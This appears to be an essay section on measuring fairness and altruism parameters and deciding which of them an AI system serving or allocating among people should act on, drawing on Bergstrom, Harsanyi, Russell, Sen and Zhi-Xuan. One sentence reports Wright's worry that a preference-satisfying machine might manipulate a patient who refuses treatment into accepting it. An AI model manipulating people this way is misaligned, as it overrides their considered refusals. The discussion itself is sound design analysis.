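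An analyst can test whether the estimate of β depends on the available options by adding or removing one that few people would choose. If the estimate changes, the analyst can either estimate β from options like those in the situation of interest or add a term for how an action compares with the alternatives.

### Whether the parameters stay the same

Even a well-measured fairness preference could change before an analyst uses the measurement. Oliveira and colleagues found that people shared more onions after someone had helped them. Another experiment shows that people can learn from a stranger to dislike having more than others.

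Two groups of 100 people responded to ultimatum offers of 10 to 90 cents out of a dollar. They then made the same decisions on behalf of another responder, and after each decision learned whether that person would have accepted. This person rejected offers that gave them too little and, for one of the groups, also rejected offers that gave them too much. Finally, the participants responded to offers for themselves again.

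In the group that had acted for someone who disliked being ahead, rejections of 70-cent offers rose by about 9 percentage points and rejections of 90-cent offers by about 12. The other group showed no such change. Rejections of even splits did not rise, so participants had not simply become more eager to punish. A model in which participants worked out the other person's α and β explained their learning better than models in which they learned a separate response to each offer.

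If choices are not noisy, these rejections require a β above Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1. Accepting 90 cents when the proposer keeps 10 is worth 90 − 80β, so rejecting it requires a β above 1.125, and rejecting 70 cents requires a β above 1.75. If choices are noisy, a smaller increase in β would also produce some extra rejections. But participants may have followed what they learned somebody else approved of, without coming to care more about the proposer's payoff. Testing them in a different game a week later would help to distinguish a lasting change from a wish to conform.

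The main lesson for analysts is to record what people saw and did before the measurement. For example, a β measured just after a team watched a colleague turn down an undeserved bonus may not describe the same team a month earlier.

### Telling noise from real differences

Two measurements of the same person can also disagree even when the person hasn't changed. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) study this for attitudes to risk in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. They compare direct choices between two options with valuations, in which people state the amount that would make two options equally good. People usually seem more risk-averse in choices, which many researchers have taken as a sign that people have no stable preferences or that one method is biased.

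O'Donoghue and colleagues show that stable preferences can produce such a gap if the two methods are noisy in different ways. They assume that each person favours the same option more than half the time under both methods. The same reasoning applies to fairness. Suppose 40% of people prefer an even split and the rest prefer an uneven one.

| | Share of people | Favour the even split in choices | Favour the even split in valuations |
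|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the even split | 40% | 95% | 55% |
| Prefer the uneven split | 60% | 45% | 10% |
| Whole group | 100% | 65% | 28% |

Judging by choices, most people want equality. Judging by valuations, most do not. Yet nobody's preference differs between the two.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this idea to 323 earlier experiments and 424 more recent ones. Between 70 and 80% showed the usual gap. But even under strict assumptions about noise, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones differed significantly from what stable preferences allow.

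That test is weak because so many results are compatible with stable preferences. The recent experiments also recorded choices and valuations from the same people, which allows a stronger test. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, and rejected stability in about 80% of 84 datasets. Choices implied more risk aversion than valuations in about half of the datasets, and less in the other half. A rejection could also mean that the distributions aren't normal.

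Noise may also explain some of the weak links between games that Blanco and colleagues found. Random error in two measurements lowers the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{q_1 q_2}$$

where q₁ and q₂ are the correlations that each measurement would have with a repeat of itself. If the true correlation is 0.6 and both q₁ and q₂ are 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.3. Blanco and colleagues found a correlation of 0.10 between β and contributions among the 41 people with a β above 0.3. With 41 people, even a correlation of 0.3 would narrowly miss statistical significance. Since each person played each game once, we cannot tell how much of the weakness is noise. Repeating each task would have answered this.

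### A checklist of tests

An analyst should begin by repeating the original task, because a measurement that cannot predict itself will not predict anything else.

| Test | What failure means |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same task with the same people | The estimate is too noisy or the preference has changed; collect more choices and compare short gaps with long ones |
| Measure the parameter by a second method | If the methods disagree more than noise allows, the estimate belongs to one method and should not stand in for the other |
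| Predict a new game better than a selfish model and a simple average do | The formula adds nothing to forecasts of that game |
| Predict individuals better than shuffled parameters do | The estimates may describe the group, but not its members |
| Replace the partner with a computer | Choices that stay the same reflect confusion or habit; refit on a simpler task |
| Let people avoid knowing the effect on others | The estimate includes a wish to look fair and will overstate generosity when the effects are easy to ignore |
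| Add an option to take money | The estimate depends on the options offered; measure it again with realistic ones |

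## Deciding which part an AI system should act on

Even if the estimates pass these tests and show both people's self-interested utilities and how much they care about each other, the designer still has to decide which of the two the system should act on. A system that serves several people gives some of them more weight than others if it acts on everything they want, although doing so may seem respectful.

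### Counting Ben twice

A system has to choose between options X and Y for Ann and Ben. Ann values Ben's welfare as much as her own (λ = 1), and Ben cares only about himself.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's self-interested utility | 6 | 3 |
| Ben's self-interested utility | 2 | 4 |
| **Sum of self-interested utilities** | **8** | **7** |
| Ann's full utility | 8 | 7 |
| Ben's full utility | 2 | 4 |
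| **Sum of full utilities** | **10** | **11** |

The second sum favours Y because it includes Ben's welfare twice, once in his own utility and once in Ann's. Ann would choose X, even though she cares about Ben as much as about herself. A system that adds up full utilities therefore chooses Y and imposes a larger sacrifice on Ann than she would choose to make.

In such a sum, a person's weight is 1 plus the altruism weights that others give them. Someone with ten friends who each have a λ of 0.2 towards them counts three times as much as a person nobody cares about. If six colleagues dislike a worker and each have a λ of −0.2 towards them, the worker's weight is −0.2, so the system would treat any gain to that worker as a loss. Double counting is harmless only if concern is spread evenly. For example, if Ben cared about Ann as much as she cares about him, X would have the higher total, 16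 to 14.

Scaling each person's weights to add up to 1, so that everyone has the same total influence, makes matters worse. Ann's utility then gives half its weight to her own welfare and half to Ben's, so in the sum her welfare counts 0.5 times and Ben's counts 1.5 times, and Y wins by 7.5 to 6.

Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, works through a similar case and also concludes that only each person's own welfare should count. But he makes an exception for what people feel, so if Ann is happier when Ben does well, her happiness counts as part of her own welfare. In his example, a lottery decides which of two people must die, one with no close friends and the other with many relatives who would suffer. Counting the relatives' grief is not double counting, because the grief affects their own welfare.

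This exception is hard to apply to an estimated λ, because we can infer from Ann's choices that her λ is 1, but not what share m of her concern is pleasure at Ben's success, which the table leaves out. With that pleasure included, her own welfare is 6 + 2m under X and 3 + 4m under Y. After adding Ben's welfare, Y has the higher total if m is above one half.

### When altruism can be left out

Economists face the same question when they compare the costs and benefits of public projects. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who could move to a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. Alice would pay $100 for a study and Bob would pay $100 for a lounge. Each would also pay $50 for the other to have the room they want. The benefits total $300 if we count these altruistic values and $200 if we don't.

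If they take the flat and split the rent, Alice pays $125 for a room worth $100 to her, and so does Bob. Each loses $25 and is sorry about the other's loss. The $300 figure is misleading because it includes Alice's pleasure at Bob's lounge but not her regret at his higher rent. An analyst or an AI system would get $300 by asking each of them how much they would pay for the flat. Bergstrom suggests asking instead how much they value only their own benefits.

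His general result applies when people are *purely altruistic*, meaning they want others to have more of whatever those others want for themselves. If the sum of everyone's private values exceeds the cost of a project, there is a way to share the cost that makes everybody better off by both their selfish and their altruistic standards. Suppose Ann and Ben's units are coins. If the system picks X and Ann gives Ben 2.5 coins, they have 3.5 and 4.5, which is better for both than the 3 and 4 they would have under Y.

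Some projects that fail this test would still please everyone. A parent who values each dollar of benefit to a child at $1.50 would pay $100 for something worth $80 to the child, but giving the child $100 in cash would be better still. Bergstrom therefore also considers situations where no transfer of money could benefit everybody. Under standard assumptions about diminishing returns, private values are then enough to show whether to provide more or less of a public good. If one more unit costs more than the sum of its private values, no increase can make everyone better off.

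The difference is large enough to matter in practice. Bergstrom cites a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in which people in Greensboro said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for all North Carolinians as to reduce it for themselves alone. Not all economists accept Bergstrom's conclusion. Hanemann, for example, holds that a value based on altruism is as legitimate as any other.

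The result also has limits that matter for fairness preferences. Some people care about a particular part of others' lives, like a father who wants his grown daughter to have a safer car when she would rather have the money. Jones-Lee showed that when people care about others' safety in this way, the right measure lies between the private and full values. The result does not cover inequity aversion, because someone with a positive α can be worse off when others gain. If α is 0.8, moving from (5, 5) to (6, 12) gives both people more coins but lowers the first person's utility from 5 to 1.2.

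The double-counting argument also doesn't apply in the same way to dislike of inequality. The sum of self-interested utilities already includes Ben's welfare, so Ann's concern for it adds nothing new. But that sum doesn't include equality, so (9, 1) and (5, 5) count as equally good. A designer who discards people's fairness preferences has to decide how much equality matters in some other way.

In *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe propose counting these preferences. Their system asks people for their α and β as well as what they want, then maximises the sum of Fehr and Schmidt utilities. Suppose two people both have α = 0.4 and β = 0.2. The split (9, 3) has a total of 12, but its gap of 6 lowers the utility of the person behind by 2.4 and that of the person ahead by 1.2, which leaves 8.4. The system therefore chooses (5, 5), which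 is worth 10. Shirali and colleagues prove that the relative loss in total self-interested utility grows at most in proportion to people's inequality aversion, regardless of the number of people. But a single person's loss can grow with the size of the group.

### Whose wishes should have no weight

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi separates two kinds of preference. Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour and favour oneself, one's family and one's friends. Moral preferences, which others sometimes call ethical preferences, give everyone's interests the same weight, and people consult them only when they make an effort to be impartial. In Harsanyi's example, a man who prefers capitalism because it has made him a millionaire expresses only a personal preference.

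Harsanyi wants to maximise social utility, which he defines as an average of people's personal utilities after two corrections. First, he replaces their actual preferences with those they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. Then he removes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they survive this reflection. He excludes them because he thinks our duties to others rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", because his malicious preferences don't count.

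This removes hostile preferences but leaves personal preferences that favour friends and family, so Ben would still count twice. Harsanyi's later essay *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* goes further and excludes all *external preferences* from social utility. The term comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who defined them in 1977 as preferences about which goods and opportunities other people receive. He objected that counting such preferences makes a person's share depend on how much others like or despise them, an objection that applies to favouritism as well as prejudice.

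According to Riley (2008), in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, Dworkin doubted that anyone could remove external preferences cleanly, because they are sometimes inseparable from what people want for themselves. A racist's wish to live in an all-white street is about his own home, but he has it only because he is prejudiced. A model that counts this wish as self-interested utility will therefore include the prejudice. Dworkin took this as a reason to reject utilitarianism as unfair. According to Riley, Harsanyi responded by excluding some choices because of their content, without trying to separate the motives behind them.

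Ng objects that excluding every external preference would also exclude a mother's grief for her child. But his own rule, which counts all feelings, would seem to count the pain of envy and a racist's discomfort too. He accepts that practical difficulties and bad side effects may justify ignoring some of these feelings.

In *Provably Beneficial AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a robot whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which it has to learn from behaviour. Some of these preferences are nasty, so he suggests that the robot should "zero out negative-altruism preferences", such as sadism, pride and envy. In a model with a single λ, this means replacing every negative λ with 0.

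Removing only the hostile part can bias the result. Suppose Carl receives 5 whichever option the system chooses, but resents Ben, with λ = −1.

| Policy | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count self-interest only | 13 | 12 | X |
| Count everything | 13 | 12 | X |
| Count all but hostile preferences | 15 | 16 | Y |

If the system counts all preferences, Carl's malice towards Ben happens to cancel Ann's altruism towards him, so Ben has a weight of 1. If a designer removes only the malice, Ben's weight rises to 2. To make people count equally, the designer has to remove the altruism as well.

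### Envy or a sense of injustice

Setting a negative λ to 0 is easy once someone has estimated it, but much of what looks like envy appears in Fehr and Schmidt's α. Someone with α = 0.8 may resent a colleague's success, or may believe that two people who did the same work should get the same pay. Choices between splits give the same α in both cases. Russell's rule would discard α in the first case and should keep it in the second, while Shirali and colleagues' system counts it in both.

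A wrong decision can cost the user money. If an assistant treats this person's α as envy and sets it to 0, it will accept ultimatum offers of 1 coin out of 100 that the person would reject, and anyone who knows this will offer only 1 coin.

Even a designer who is certain that α is envy may not know how much to remove. As an earlier section showed, someone with α = 0, β = 0.5 and no altruism makes the same choices between two-person splits as someone with λ = 0.25, α = 0.25 and β = 0.375. Both prefer (5, 5) to (4, 10). After the designer sets α to 0, the first person still prefers (5, 5), but the second now values (4, 10) at 6.5 and (5, 5) at 6.25. An assistant acting on these values would choose (4, 10) for the second person, leaving them with one coin fewer. Their choices can't show whether it should, because the first person would make the same ones.

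Someone who also gives up money when they are ahead, or objects when a stranger gets less, is more likely to be acting on a principle than on envy. An analyst can also vary the cause of the gap. A person who accepts a colleague's higher pay when it reflects longer hours, but not when it reflects favouritism, is responding to something other than the gap itself.

Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* separates spite and envy from the punishment of people who break social norms. It cites money-burning games, in which players can pay to destroy each other's money. If both players start with the same amount and neither has done anything wrong, burning the other's money does not correct an injustice.

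Such tests show what triggers a person's objection, but somebody still has to judge whether the objection is justified. A worker may resent a colleague's inherited house and sincerely call it unjust. Whether that is envy depends on one's view of inheritance, and more data about the worker's choices will not settle it. Similarly, Harsanyi praised Leonard Nelson's idea of counting only legitimate interests, but noted that Nelson had given no clear criterion for them.

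### Acting against one's own satisfaction

All these positions treat a person's concern for others as something that either adds to their utility or should be taken out of it. The economist Amartya Sen questioned this in *Rational Fools* (1977). He distinguishes *sympathy*, where another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from *commitment*, where you act to stop the suffering because you think it is wrong. Acting on a commitment is not a kind of personal satisfaction, and you expect to be worse off for it.

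Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got the small one. If the first boy had wanted the small apple out of sympathy, he would have lost nothing. His anger suggests that he wanted the large one and would have taken the small one out of politeness.

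A system that watched the first boy choose small apples would infer that he prefers them. If it then handed out apples itself, it would always give him the small one. But his commitment is about how he should act when he chooses, so we can't infer from it which apple he would like to receive.

Ng offers a thought experiment to show that people would sacrifice their own happiness for others. You have two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first sends you to bliss and everyone else to hell. The second gives you very slightly less bliss and everyone else a good life. You will forget the choice at once, so guilt cannot affect your happiness. Ng would press the second button without hesitation and expects most people to do the same. Real cases are less clear-cut. In a survey that Bergstrom describes, about 40% of people who would pay to restore animal populations said they wanted to do their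 "fair share", which sounds more like a duty than a benefit.

In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) uses Kant's ethics to make a related objection to Russell's approach. People can have reasons to help others or keep a promise that don't depend on their inclinations, and a machine that treats every choice as an attempt to satisfy preferences will misunderstand people who act on such reasons. Wright worries that such a machine might manipulate somebody who refuses painful treatment into accepting what they "really" want, when it should first respect their refusal.

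A utility function can still reproduce committed choices by giving them a high value, which may be enough for prediction. This becomes a problem when the system treats that value as a benefit to the person and adds it to other people's benefits.

### Agreeing on norms

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that preferences are the right target. Preferences change over time and with context, and people build them from deeper values and reasons. A person may also be unable to put all their values on one scale. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

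Whether double counting is acceptable then depends on the system's role. The people affected by a system that allocates hospital beds might agree that it should consider medical need and waiting time, and ignore how many friends a patient has. The system could follow that rule without estimating anyone's λ.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticise developers for mistaking judgements about a particular norm for overall preferences. This happens, for example, when a single reward mixes raters' views of what is fair with what they want for themselves.

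Agreement has its own problems. Somebody must decide who takes part and what happens if they disagree, and people bring their envy and prejudice to the negotiation. A norm such as "divide the work fairly" also needs interpretation, and the fairness formulas remain useful for that. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is a broad review that sets out a research agenda and doesn't claim to settle these questions. But norms have one practical advantage over Russell's rule because they can refer to conduct, and "do not damage a third party's work" is easier to apply than "ignore the user's envy".

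### Three policies for two kinds of system

The right policy depends on whether the system acts for one person or divides things among many. The table shows the information the system needs for each policy.

| Policy | Assistant to one person | System allocating among many |
|---|---|---|
| Count self-interest only | The user's self-interested utility, separate from the social part | Everyone's self-interested utility on a common scale, and a rule for how much equality matters |
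| Count everything | The user's full utility, including how it changes with the people involved | Everyone's full utility on a common scale, and whether bystanders' wishes count |
| Count all but hostile preferences | The user's full utility, its separate parts, and the motive behind each objection to others' gains | The same for every person, on a common scale |

An assistant that counts only self-interest would serve its user poorly, because it would advise against buying presents and would keep a bonus that the user wants to share. Since the assistant does not add up other people's utilities, it cannot double count, so its designer should start from everything the user wants, including their commitments. For example, if the first boy sends an assistant to pick an apple for him, it should take the small one.

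The danger is that the user wants to harm someone. Limiting what the assistant may do handles most such cases better than trying to remove envy from the utility function. The assistant can refuse to sabotage a rival's application whatever the user's motive, and can still turn down an insulting offer for the user. Such a limit will miss some spite, for instance when the user rejects a fair deal only to disappoint the other side, but people are usually free to reject deals for bad reasons.

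For a system that allocates among many people, counting every preference is the worst of the three policies, because what each person gets then depends on popularity and prejudice. The slight preferences of many bystanders can also outweigh the needs of the few people affected. Removing only the hostile preferences still gives popular people an advantage, and it requires the system to judge everyone's motives.

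Such a system should therefore start from self-interested utilities, including the pleasure and grief that people feel on others' behalf where there is separate evidence of these. The designer also needs a rule for distribution, and people's views about fairness should help to set it, either as Harsanyi's moral preferences or as part of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' negotiation. These views should not be added to the sum of utilities as extra benefits. Gates and colleagues' drinks task, where participants with no stake favoured the less happy guest, is one way to find out what rule people want from a neutral decision-maker.

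The utilities themselves are harder to get. To infer them from behaviour, we have to observe people in several groups and make assumptions to put their utilities on a common scale. Asking people Bergstrom's question is simpler, but those who know that only their own benefit counts have a reason to exaggerate it. An altruist like Ann could instead understate hers so that Ben gets more.
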